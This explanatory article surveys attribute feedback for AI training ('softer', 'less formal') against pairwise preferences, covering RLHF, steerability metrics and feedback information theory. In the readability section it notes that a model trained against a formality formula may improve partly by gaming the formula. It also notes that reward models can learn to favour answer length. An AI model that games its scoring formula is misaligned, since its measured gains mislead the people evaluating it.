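# Training AI systems with "more" and "less" feedback on named behavioral attributes

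## What feedback on a named attribute is

In attribute feedback, a person corrects an AI system by naming a property of its behavior and asking for more or less of it, such as "less aggressive", "more formal", or "more concise". An attribute can be any property that people have a word for and that behavior can show to a greater or lesser degree. Most systems that learn from human judgments learn instead from preference pairs, each made up of two outputs and a person's choice of the better one, with no reason given.

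An example from *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) shows the difference. The owners of a humanoid household robot want it to step more softly, and take smaller steps, while people are asleep. They could watch two short clips of the robot crossing the hall and choose one, or they could watch a single clip and say "softer, and smaller steps".

### What the learner receives

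Either way, the feedback is based on a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions an agent goes through in one attempt at a task. For the robot, a state might include the positions of its joints and feet, and an action might be the commands to its motors. A clip shows part of a trajectory.

When the owner chooses between clips, the learner records the choice but not the reason for it, such as the sound of the footsteps. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) stored each comparison as a triple containing the two segments and a label that put all its weight on the preferred one. If a person judged the segments equally good, the label split its weight evenly, and if the person could not compare them, the pair was left out of the database. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to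 answer.

When the owner speaks instead, the learner in Guan and colleagues' setup gets the one clip it has just shown and a set of pairs, each made of an attribute and a direction. Here the pairs are (softness, increase) and (step size, decrease). The direction has only two values, so the learner does not find out how large either change should be. The owner is also asking for a behavior that the robot may never have produced, whereas a preference pair ranks two existing behaviors, both of which may be bad.

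### From comparisons to a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward for how well it did, and adjusts its behavior to earn more. Nobody has a formula for scoring how quietly an agent walks through a house, and a person cannot score every step. Christiano and colleagues noted that using human feedback directly as the reward would be impractical for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead trained a second network, the reward model, to score behavior in place of the person.

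In their version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a loop with three parts. The agent acts and adjusts its behavior to raise its score from the reward model. Meanwhile, the system picks pairs of segments from that behavior and asks a person to choose between them. The reward model adjusts its scores to fit the person's choices, and the agent then trains against the adjusted scores. People had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

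To fit scores to choices, the learner needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write R(A) for the total reward that the model gives clip A, added up over its steps, and R(B) for clip B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Suppose the reward model gives a soft-footed clip 1.5 and a stomping clip 0.5, a difference of 1. The formula then predicts that the owner will pick the soft one about 73% of the time. A difference of 2 would raise that to 88%, and equal scores would make it 50%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

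Training then penalizes the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the owner picks the soft clip and 1.31 if the owner picks the stomping clip, and the scores shift much further in the second case. To correct for carelessness, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of a choice never exceeds 95%, however large the score difference.

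A choice between two clips may not show which attribute the owner preferred. Suppose the preferred clip was one unit softer and one unit slower. A reward model that scores only softness and one that scores only slowness can each produce a score difference of 1. Both then give the owner's choice a probability of 73% and receive the same penalty. To separate them, the owner has to judge another pair in which the softer clip is not also the slower one. The statement (softness, increase) favors the softness model without a second comparison, provided that the learner interprets "softness" as the owner does.

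This method from 2017 is still in use. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), on agents that learn from stored data, treats Bradley-Terry as the common link between preferences and rewards. For language models the trajectory is a piece of text, and *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes the same sequence, in which people make comparisons and the model is then optimized against what the learner inferred from them, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe that pairwise choice is so dominant that people often use "RLHF" to mean only learning from preferences. They regard pairwise choice as a very limited way for people to communicate with a machine.

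### Name, direction and degree

"Much softer" packs three ingredients into two words. It names an attribute, gives a direction along it, and gives a degree. Discussions of richer feedback tend to run these together, but each can turn up without the others:

| What the owner says | Name | Direction | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The second clip is better" | no | yes (overall) | no |
| "The second clip is much better" | no | yes (overall) | yes |
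| "Three out of five" | no | no | yes |
| "Softness is what decided it" | yes | no | no |
| "Softer" | yes | yes | no |
| "Much softer" | yes | yes | yes |

The "much better" label is common in language-model training. For example, the reward models in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) learn from preferences rated by strength. Such a label records how strongly a person preferred one answer, but not why. A bare score for one clip, such as three out of five, is even less informative because it doesn't indicate what the robot should change.

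People can also name an attribute without giving a direction. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, asked people to compare two ways of driving a car and then to say which feature was most responsible for their preference, out of seven that included speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. People gave only the feature's name, so "speed" could mean that they liked the chosen car for being fast or for being slow, and the comparison settles which. In the paper's formula, the probability that a person names a feature grows with how much the two drives differ on it, multiplied by how much that person cares about it. Basu and colleagues also tried letting people say "I don't know", in which case the learner used the comparison alone.

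Guan and colleagues made the opposite choice and used feedback that gives an attribute's name and a direction, with no comparison. The feedback also leaves out degree, so their system has to find the right amount by trying values and asking again.

These choices determine what an experiment can show. The study by Basu and colleagues can show whether naming an attribute helps someone who is already making comparisons. A study of "slightly better" against "much better" tests only the effect of degree. A study that replaces comparisons with feedback such as "softer" changes several things at once, so a large gain could come from naming the attribute or from having the owner correct one clip toward a goal instead of ranking two.

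### Where the idea came from

Shoppers gave software feedback on named attributes well before anyone gave it to robots. In the mid-1990s, Burke, Hammond and Young built systems that let people search by criticizing the last result they had seen, including one for finding apartments in Chicago (*Knowledge-Based Navigation of Complex Information Spaces*, 1996). A related system, the restaurant guide Entree, went online in the summer of 1996 with buttons such as "Less $$", "Nicer" and "Quieter".

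*The Wasabi Personal Shopper* (Burke, 1999) describes how the system responded to a click on "Nicer". It removed every candidate whose niceness value did not exceed the current item's, then ranked the rest by their similarity to the current item. In Burke's example, a wine buyer looks at a $45 Pinot Noir, clicks "Less $$", and gets another well-rated Pinot Noir for $10 less. The ranking step reflects how people use these words. Someone who asks for "cheaper" wants a cheaper item that is otherwise like this one, just as the robot's owner who asks for softer steps still wants the robot to walk.

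In *Dynamic Critiquing*, Reilly, McCarthy and colleagues defined a critique as a directional preference over a feature, and saw it as an advantage that the user never has to supply a value. They also discussed an awkward case from an earlier car recommender, whose "sportier" button raised engine size and acceleration and allowed the price to go up. The designer had decided that the word covered all three features.

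A catalog lists price but not softness, so a system needs a way to measure softness before it can act on "softer". The method for measuring attributes of this kind came from computer vision. When Parikh and Grauman (2011) wrote *Relative Attributes*, image-recognition systems treated attributes as present or absent, so a face was either smiling or not. They argued that this fails for a half-smile, which people label inconsistently. People would also have trouble agreeing on a number for how strongly someone is smiling, but Parikh and Grauman expected much better agreement on whether one person is smiling more than another. They therefore collected ordered pairs of images for each attribute and learned a ranking function from them, which gives any new image a score for that attribute. One use they had in mind was search, where a user could ask for similar shoes that are "shinier". Kovashka,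 Parikh and Grauman (2012) then used relative attributes for this kind of feedback in image search.

Guan and colleagues applied the idea to agents. Unlike an attribute of a photograph, the softness of a walk is spread over many moments, so their attributes describe whole trajectories. They also had to connect the attribute scores to a reward that an agent can pursue. To learn the scores, they reused the Bradley-Terry formula but replaced the probability that a person prefers clip A with the probability that clip A shows more of the attribute. This form of attribute feedback still uses pairwise comparisons, but someone makes them earlier, when sorting clips by softness, so the owner doesn't have to make them later.

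### The case for words and the case for comparisons

Guan and colleagues call binary comparison an impoverished way for people to communicate. They think feedback on a named attribute narrows down what the owner meant far more than a choice between two options does, and that once a system has learned "softness" for one household, it can use the word with the next.

Unexplained choices can also reward things nobody had in mind. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed a public data set in which 1,396 people first rated how much seven attributes of AI answers mattered to them, such as being factual or creative, and then scored 29,347 answers from the language models of late 2023. Length, which the survey never mentioned, was the feature most strongly tied to the scores. Among answers to the same prompt, an extra standard deviation of length was associated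 with 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale. Raters also tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative. A reward model trained only on scores or winners could easily learn to favor longer answers when raters meant to reward more informative ones.

A strong argument for comparisons is that people can use them to judge qualities they cannot put into words. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks in which a person can recognize the right behavior but not demonstrate it. Guan and colleagues accept the point. A standard simulated humanoid, rewarded for explicit quantities such as speed and control force, learns to run at the specified speed but looks unnatural. Few people could write down what is missing, but anyone can pick the more natural of two clips.

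People can also be wrong about what they want. Basu and colleagues report from earlier work that people think they want a self-driving car to drive as they do, but actually want a more defensive one. Someone with that belief would give clear, confident feedback on an attribute and make the car drive less defensively than they want. Watching two drives would be more likely to expose the mistake.

Chen and colleagues found that participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, so a concrete request helped predict what they rewarded. Their relative priorities among the seven broad attributes did not detectably predict that weight. On average, people who ranked an attribute highly also did not reward text that scored higher on a simple measure of it, such as the density of names and numbers for factual content. The simple measures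 were partly at fault, because stated priorities did match ratings when Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' impressions of how factual or creative each model was. The study is observational and cannot show that training on requests for brevity would have produced a better chatbot. But it suggests that "shorter" is a safer instruction to act on than "more helpful", because what the model learns from it is more likely to match what the person meant.

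Different forms of feedback can be combined. Guan and colleagues want the learned reward to cover what the owner cannot express, such as how to walk naturally, while the owner sets softness and step size in words. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system in which a person chooses between two options, and the system then displays, in plain language, what it is about to infer from that choice, so that the person can confirm or edit each inference. The person has to recognize when a description is wrong but does not have to come up with the vocabulary.

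Setting up the vocabulary takes work, which complicates the comparison between the two kinds of feedback. Before the owner can say "softer", engineers have to collect clips of walking and order them by softness. In a plain-language summary of the 2022 work, under the same title, Guan (2023) lists reducing that labeling effort as a goal for future research. Counting only the owner's answers understates the effort behind attribute feedback, but the labeling shouldn't all be counted against the first owner, since every later owner can use the same scale.

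## How control along an attribute is measured

Suppose a person asks a chatbot to make a letter harder to read, and the new version is somewhat harder to read and much more formal. A preference pair would record only whether the person liked the new version better. A reading-difficulty score would show that the letter became harder to read, but not that the change fell short of the goal or that the letter also underwent an unrequested change in tone.

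Steerability is how closely a system's behavior matches a requested point in a space of attributes. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure it for language models that rewrite text. The method scores each text on several attributes, then separates changing the requested attributes by the wrong amount (miscalibration) from changing attributes that weren't in the request (side effects).

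### Splitting the error in two

Each attribute gets a scale from 0 to 1, so a text becomes a point with one coordinate per attribute. Write s for the source text, g for the goal and o for the output. The steering error is the straight-line distance between what the person wanted and what the model produced:

steering error = |g − o|

The requested change is the arrow from s to g. Part of the error lies along that arrow, because the model went too far or not far enough, and the rest lies at right angles to it. To separate them, first compute

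k = (g − o) · (g − s) / |g − s|²

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the products. Then

miscalibration = |k|

orthogonality = |(g − o) − k(g − s)| / |o − s|

Miscalibration is the overshoot or shortfall as a fraction of the requested change. Orthogonality, which measures side effects, is the size of the change perpendicular to the requested direction divided by the size of the total change. A perfect rewrite scores zero on both measures.

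For example, a source text might score (0.3, 0.4) on reading difficulty and formality. Someone wants it harder to read but no more formal, so the goal is (0.6, 0.4). The model returns a text that scores (0.5, 0.6). On the scales that Chang and colleagues used, the source reads at about a US sixth-grade level, the goal at ninth grade and the output at eighth.

The gap between goal and output is (0.1, −0.2), so the steering error is √(0.01 + 0.04), or 0.22. The model covered 0.2 of the 0.3 requested, which makes the miscalibration 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. It also raised formality by 0.2, for a total movement of 0.28. The orthogonality is therefore 0.2/0.28, or 0.71.

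Other outputs for the same request show why it helps to have all three numbers:

| Output | What happened | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.6) | somewhat harder, too formal | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| (0.38, 0.4) | barely harder, same formality | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | right difficulty, too formal | 0.20 | 0 | 0.55 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | source copied unchanged | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
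| (0.9, 0.4) | twice the requested change | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |

The first two outputs have the same steering error, but the first mainly has to become less formal, while the second only has to become harder to read. The last two get identical scores because miscalibration doesn't depend on the sign of the error. A model that does nothing therefore scores the same as one that overdoes every change, and copying the source gets a perfect score for side effects.

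Orthogonality is also the sine of the angle between the requested direction and the direction in which the text moved, so a score of 0.71 means the two were 45 degrees apart. The score doesn't show which attribute changed unintentionally. Researchers need a table of how much each attribute moves every other one to see that, like the cross-effect matrix in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). Orthogonality also can't detect damage to anything outside the chosen attributes, so *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a benchmark for steering vectors, tests fluency and general abilities as well.

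### Results on rewriting text

Chang and colleagues measured four attributes by formula. Reading difficulty was the Flesch-Kincaid grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Their formality score, which comes from Heylighen and Dewaele, rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. Lexical diversity reflects how long a text runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive, and length is based on a word count. To set the scales, they scored 8,303 news articles, passages from novels, Reddit posts and television recaps, then rescaled the middle 95% of scores on each measure to run from 0 to 1.

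The researchers then drew 32 goals for each of 64 source texts, for a total of 2,048 requests. Each goal changed three of the four attributes and kept the fourth the same. They used a template to phrase each goal, with "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5, and no modifier for changes in between. Because "slightly" could mean 0.12 or 0.18, they sorted goals and outputs into bins that matched the wording before computing any errors.

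Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had a median steering error of 0.452, while choosing attribute levels at random would give 0.770. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. Larger models were better at judging how much to change, with median miscalibration of 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects, measured by orthogonality, barely decreased with size. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median orthogonality, 0.718, which is about 46 degrees from the intended direction. A step in a random direction through four dimensions has a median orthogonality of about 0.91.

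In ordinary writing, difficult texts tend to be formal, and requests that went against this pattern were harder to meet. Llama-3.3-70B had a median error of 0.404 when a request moved reading difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions, as in "harder to read and less formal".

Chang and colleagues tried three remedies, starting with better prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. They told the model to change nothing else, had it plan its edits first, or gave it specific editing instructions. The lowest miscalibration they report with these prompts was 0.444, down from 0.667, but side effects stayed severe under every prompt.

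The second remedy, best-of-N sampling, generates N rewrites and keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four tries, Llama-3.1-8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than any model's with one try. So even a small model can produce accurate rewrites but rarely does. Beyond that, each doubling of N lowered the median by at most 0.031. The method also needs a formula for choosing the best rewrite, and someone asking for a "warmer" letter doesn't have one.

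The third was reinforcement learning, with steering error as the penalty. Here the researchers simplified the task to two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, with one requested at a time. These are averages over 1,024 requests on texts that the model had not seen in training:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
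| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full steering error cut that error by 60%, and the trained model did far better in one try than the untrained model did in 128. Nearly all of the gain came from better calibration. Average orthogonality rose slightly, but the untrained model's score looks better than it should because that model returned the source text unchanged for 13% of requests, which the trained model never did. The models in the last two rows were each trained on only one part of the error. Rewarding only low orthogonality produced a model that had almost no side effects but was useless at making the requested change. Rewarding only calibration more than doubled side effects,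 and even calibration was worse than with training on the full error.

The researchers also tested the trained model on requests to change both attributes, a kind it had never seen in training. Before training, orthogonality was 0.114 higher on requests that moved the two in opposite directions than on requests that moved them together. Afterward the gap was 0.005, which the researchers took as a sign that the model could control the attributes more independently. But orthogonality on the opposed requests barely changed, from 0.330 to 0.317. The gap closed mainly because orthogonality on the matched requests got worse, rising from 0.216 to 0.322. Some of that rise may again be because the model stopped copying, but the smaller gap is weak evidence that training made control of the two attributes more independent.

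Chang and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's models dated from January 2024 to April 2025, along with Llama 3, Qwen3 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. All of these models are now at least a year and a half old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on the leading models of 2026. Scale improved calibration much more than it reduced side effects, which gives some reason to expect side effects in newer models, but that finding comes from comparing only these older models. The 2026 studies below measure narrower things, on small or inexpensive models.

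### Tolerances, rankings and slopes

Distance from the goal is a good measure for a single attempt. When a person can keep correcting the system, as the robot's owner does in Guan and colleagues' setup, it makes more sense to measure whether the behavior ends up close enough to the goal and how many rounds of feedback that takes. The experimenter picks a tolerance and counts an attempt as a success if the behavior ends up within it.

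The success rate and the average rounds to success both depend heavily on the tolerance. Suppose a text has to move by 0.3 and each correction closes half of the remaining gap. It gets within 0.1 of the goal after two rounds, but needs four to get within 0.02. Two studies can't be compared on either measure unless they used similar tolerances.

Another approach is to request answers at a series of levels and measure how much of the attribute each one shows. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024) built an early benchmark for this in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*. It has 1,500 questions and asks for answers at ten levels of anger, happiness, formality, understandability or conciseness. They measured conciseness by counting words. For the other attributes, they had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers and pick the one that showed more of the attribute,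 then converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If one answer is rated 100 points above another, there is a 64% chance that GPT-4 will pick it.

The benchmark then measures how far the average rating at each level is from where it should be, how much ratings vary between questions at the same level, and whether the answers are still relevant. The second measure is needed because a setting can have the right average rating while producing mild irritation on one question and fury on the next. Of the prompted models, GPT-4 had the lowest average error on three of the five attributes. The largest Llama 2 model had larger errors than the smallest on anger, happiness and formality, and smaller errors on the other two, so size alone did not predict error.

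The wording that worked best for one model often failed on another. When Zhou and colleagues chose phrases for GPT-4 by testing them on other models, GPT-4's error on understandability rose from 0.69 to 2.30. These results are from 2023 models, but they suggest that "slightly" has to be calibrated separately for each system.

Monotonicity is a less strict test, requiring only that asking for more of an attribute produces more of it. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) requested five levels of an attribute, had GPT-4.1 judge the outputs in pairs, and computed the rank correlation between the requested order and the judged order. A perfect match scores 1, and swapping two neighboring levels lowers the score to 0.9.

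Models with 11 to 14 billion parameters usually did well with one attribute and worse with two. When Gemma-3-12B wrote arguments, its correlation for humor was 0.95 with humor alone and 0.83 when each request also set a random level of persuasiveness. For Llama-3.2-11B writing stories, the correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.33. Clarity was difficult even alone. Llama's correlation for clarity in arguments was −0.02, so the arguments it was asked to make clearest were no clearer than the rest.

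A model's output can correlate strongly with the requested level of an attribute and still change far too little. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to write with a requested emotional tone, from very negative (−1) to very positive (+1), and plotted the resulting tone against the requested tone. The correlation (0.94) and monotonicity (0.84) were both high, but the slope was only 0.26, whereas a system that matched every request would have a slope of 1. When asked for the most positive tone, the model produced text at about 0.19. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) also uses a slope, measuring how a judge's score changes with the position of a slider.

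Kim and Khalid trained the model on preference pairs of its own answers, marking the answer closer to the requested tone as better. They propose that the slope was low because there was rarely a strongly emotional answer to prefer. The most extreme answer to a prompt typically reached only 0.22 in either direction. Asking for extreme tones more often and sampling more, and more varied, answers raised the slope to 0.40, and to 0.44 on Qwen3-8B. For arousal, meaning how agitated or calm a text is, the slope on Llama stayed near 0.14. The arousal result is less certain because the study had no human readers and its automatic scorer was much less accurate on arousal.

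Calculating a slope requires the size of each request, which degree words don't specify. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, that architects should spend more time on innovation, and varied only the degree word. Ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", produced five typical amounts. The model allocated 50% of the architects' time for "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly", but 45% for the stronger word "moderately".

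The starting point also mattered. When Tabach gave the current share as 75%, all ten words led to 80%. The task was to choose a number, so models may treat degree words differently when editing prose. Tabach also did not check with people that the expected order of the words was right. Still, graded feedback can't help much if a system responds to several degrees with the same action.

### Whether the scores match what people mean

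All of these measures need a way to score the attribute. If the score tracks something other than what people mean by the attribute's name, a model that does what the person meant will look badly steered.

Flesch-Kincaid is a good test case because it is calculated only from the lengths of words and sentences. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared it with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers and found a correlation of 0.16. The best of the eight formulas they tried reached 0.37. Readers gave one summary about a lung condition 4.05 out of 5 for ease of reading, while most of the formulas placed it at college level or above. The summary explained the long medical terms it used, but no formula accounts for such explanations.

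The sample of sixty summaries of ten papers is small and unusual, and readability formulas do better on other texts. Across five data sets in *Readability Reconsidered* (2025), the rank correlation between a related Flesch formula and human judgments was between 0.32 and 0.58 in absolute value. That is strong enough to detect large changes in difficulty, but too weak to judge reliably whether a rewrite overshot by a tenth of the scale.

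Formula-based measures can show side effects that most readers would not notice. Chang and colleagues asked their reinforcement-trained model to make a celebrity news story much more informal and change nothing else. In the gossipy rewrite, the singer was "totally getting roasted" on Twitter. The story's Flesch-Kincaid grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6 because filler words had stretched the average sentence from 23 words to 33. The framework counts this as a sizable side effect on reading difficulty, though few readers would call the new version harder. Formulas can also overstate a model's improvement. This model was trained to score well on the formality formula, which rewards adverbs and interjections in an informal text whether or not they sound natural, so some of its improvement may be skill at satisfying formulas.

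Chang and colleagues used formulas because a formula gives the same answer every time and anyone can check it. They could therefore be sure that an error came from the model under test and not from an unreliable judge. They call their four measures illustrative, and the framework works with any scoring method.

The usual alternative is to use a language model as the judge. Cachola and colleagues found that five language models agreed with readers better than every formula did, with correlations from 0.45 to 0.56. A model judge in *Readability Reconsidered* reached rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.73. Zhou and colleagues found that people's choices between answers closely followed the probabilities implied by GPT-4's ratings, while GPT-3.5 was a noticeably worse judge. Labroo and colleagues ran a much smaller check, in which three people reviewed six rankings each and gave the judge 14 points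 out of 18.

Judges have their own biases. In early trials, Labroo and colleagues asked a model to rank five texts at once by humor. One judge ranked the first text it was shown last 67% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. They switched to comparing texts in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders, which cancels the effect of order.

A bias toward a writing style is harder to remove. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) scored the readability of abstracts from a leading AI conference between 1987 and 2024. Classic formulas showed a long decline, but six language models rated the abstracts as steady or slightly improving, with a jump after 2022, when AI writing assistants became common. The paper attributes the jump to a bias in the models toward the surface smoothness of text from these assistants. If that is right,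 a model judge could rate text as "clearer" just because it sounds more like a chatbot.

Chang and colleagues spread the goals evenly over the space, so "more formal but shorter" counts as much as the more common "more formal and longer". This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would be disappointed. The results stayed similar when they stopped balancing the source texts, but the goals were still evenly spread in that test.

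To show that people make such requests, they searched public logs of chatbot conversations by keyword. They found users asking for a different reading level, a more formal tone or a shorter text, and one who answered a first draft with "write less formal". Requests about varied vocabulary were scarce. Other users wanted a text to be "more awesome" or simply better, which doesn't correspond to any point in the space. They did not count how common each type of request was. If most people ask for attributes to change in the combinations that usually occur, the error they see will be closer to 0.404 than to 0.535, the error for requests that go against those combinations.

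## Theory: how much one answer tells the learner

Telling a chatbot "less formal" gives it more information than picking the better of two drafts, and information theory can measure the difference in bits. A learner gains one bit from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand, and that bit halves the remaining possibilities. An answer with N possible values carries at most log2(N) bits.

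A preference pair has two possible answers, so it carries at most 1 bit. Song, Chen and colleagues call this single bit per attempt "unreasonably uninformative" in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026).

A person who names one of K attributes and a direction, "more" or "less", has 2K possible answers, so one answer gives the learner at most log2(2K) bits. With eight attributes, that is 4 bits. If the person also chooses one of three degrees, such as "slightly", "somewhat" and "much", the maximum rises to log2(6K), or about 5.6 bits for eight attributes.

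| Kind of answer | Possible answers | Bits at most | Bits if right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two outputs | 2 | 1 | 0.28 |
| One of 8 attributes, with a direction | 16 | 4 | 2.50 |
| The same, with three degrees | 48 | 5.58 | 3.75 |

An answer carries the maximum information only if it contains no errors and every possible answer was equally likely beforehand. If the learner is already 90% sure that the owner will pick the soft-footed clip, the choice carries 0.47 bits. If half of all requests to a chatbot are for "shorter" and the other 15 answers share the rest equally, a request carries 2.95 bits instead of the maximum of 4.

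The last column allows for mistakes. When a person gives the right answer with probability p and spreads errors evenly over the other answers, each answer carries

log2(N) − H(p) − (1 − p) log2(N − 1)

bits, where H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p). The second term is the cost of not knowing whether the answer is right, and the third is the cost of not knowing which other answer would have been right.

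If both kinds of answer are right 80% of the time, the advantage of attribute feedback grows from four times to nine. It grows because 80% is not far above chance on a binary question, where a random guess is right half the time, but is far above chance with 16 answers, where a random guess is right only 6% of the time. Assuming equal accuracy favors attribute feedback, since choosing among 16 answers is harder. But a 16-way answer needs to be right only about 26% of the time to give the learner as much information as a binary answer that is right 80% of the time.

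### A target or a set of weights

These bits measure information about the answer. How much they reveal about the person's wishes depends on the form of those wishes. The person may have a target, a point in attribute space, and like an output less the farther it is from that point. If a car drives at 0.7 on an aggressiveness scale and a passenger says "less aggressive", the passenger's target is below 0.7. Once the car has dropped to 0.3, the same passenger may ask for more aggressive driving.

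In the other picture, the person's reward for an output is a weighted sum, w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is the amount of an attribute and each w is how much the person cares about it. "Less aggressive" then means that the weight on aggressiveness is negative, so less is better at every level, and a second "less aggressive" adds no information about the sign. Other attributes keep the car from becoming endlessly timid, since a car that never pushes into traffic makes slow progress. To find the right compromise, the learner needs the sizes of the weights, which it can't get from the direction alone.

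The person's choice of attribute does give some indication of size. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) simulates a speaker who multiplies each attribute's weight by the gap between the current trajectory and the best one, and is more likely to mention attributes with larger products. Suppose softness has a weight of 2 and is off by 0.3, while speed has a weight of 1 and is off by 0.4. The products are 0.6 and 0.4, so the speaker mentions softness 55% of the time, even though speed is further off. A learner that knows the rule can treat a remark about softness as evidence that softness has the larger product.

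How to interpret an attribute that a person doesn't mention also depends on whether they have a target for it. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, assume that the features a person leaves out of an explanation are irrelevant to the choice. If someone prefers one mushroom to another for its color and shape, their method swaps the two mushrooms' weights and adds the new pair to the training data with the same winner. This is reasonable if the person doesn't care about weight. But a person with a target may leave out an attribute because it is already right, and would object if it changed.

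When the owner has a target in mind, the system can find it by binary search using only directions. Suppose the robot has eight levels of softness and eight of step size, which makes 64 combinations, and its owner wants one of them. The system tries softness level 4. "Softer" leaves levels 5 to 8, so it tries 6, and another "softer" leaves 7 and 8. It then tries 7, and the owner either accepts that level or asks for softer, which leaves only 8. Three answers settle softness and three more settle step size, for a total of six, which is log2(64).

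Each answer here gives only 1 bit, no more than a preference pair, because the system chose which attribute to ask about and the owner supplied only a direction. To get more than 1 bit, the system has to let the owner choose what to mention, or mention both attributes at once, as Guan and colleagues' setup allows. Three rounds are then enough.

### Comparisons on a known map

The same search works with preference pairs. The system shows the owner two walks with the same step size, one at softness level 1 and the other at level 8. If the owner prefers whichever is closer to the target, the choice shows whether the target lies in levels 1 to 4 or 5 to 8. If it is in the upper half, comparing levels 5 and 8 halves the range again. Six comparisons find the target, the same number as with "softer" and "less soft".

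In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) consider n items at known positions in a d-dimensional space and a person who ranks them by distance from an unknown target. Each comparison shows which side of the boundary midway between two items the target is on. Their algorithm takes the items in random order and asks about a pair only if the known positions and earlier answers don't already determine the result. They prove that, on average, it finds the whole ranking, and so locates the target relative to every item, in at most a constant times d log n comparisons.

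Knowing the items' positions reduces the number of answers needed to rank them. One hundred items can be ranked in 100! ways, and picking out the correct ranking takes about 525 yes-or-no answers. If the items have known positions in two dimensions, only about 12 million rankings are possible, and 24 answers could in principle be enough. In simulations with 100 items, the algorithm never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of answers.

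Jamieson and Nowak compare this to an eye test. An optometrist who asks only "better or worse?" finds a good prescription among millions of possibilities in a handful of questions, presumably because the optometrist understands how lenses vary.

Feedback such as "softer" depends on someone having built a softness scale, and that scale could make comparisons efficient too. Much of the gain in an experiment may therefore come from knowing the scales, which is a serious challenge to the case for attribute feedback. To isolate the value of the words, an experiment would have to give both learners the same scales and let the learner that gets comparisons choose which pairs to ask about.

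The result has conditions that leave attribute feedback with some advantages. It is an average, and in two or more dimensions some arrangements of items require at least n − 1 comparisons. The learner also has to choose each pair based on earlier answers. With random pairs, it would need nearly all of the 4,950 possible comparisons among 100 items. A person who says "softer" identifies the useful question without the system having to plan. The basic version also assumes that people never make mistakes, although Jamieson and Nowak give other versions that take a vote over the answers to several related questions.

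The weights picture is a special case of the target picture, so it is covered too. If the target is extremely far away, every step toward it is an improvement, so more is always better.

### Corrections that name a feature

When nobody knows in advance which features matter, naming one can help much more. *Linear Bandits with Feature Feedback* (Oswal, Bhargava and Nowak, 2019) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses an option and receives a noisy reward that depends on only k of d features. The learner's regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option, normally grows like d√T over T rounds. If the learner also receives hints about which features are relevant, regret grows like k√T. With five relevant features out of 100, that is roughly a twentyfold reduction, ignoring constants.

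*Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) analyzes corrections that explain a mistake. In one example, the learner classifies a seahorse as a mammal and cites a horse as a similar animal. The teacher replies that a seahorse is a fish and, unlike a horse, lives in water. The feature only has to separate a group containing seahorses from a group containing horses, so it does not matter that whales, which are mammals, also live in water.

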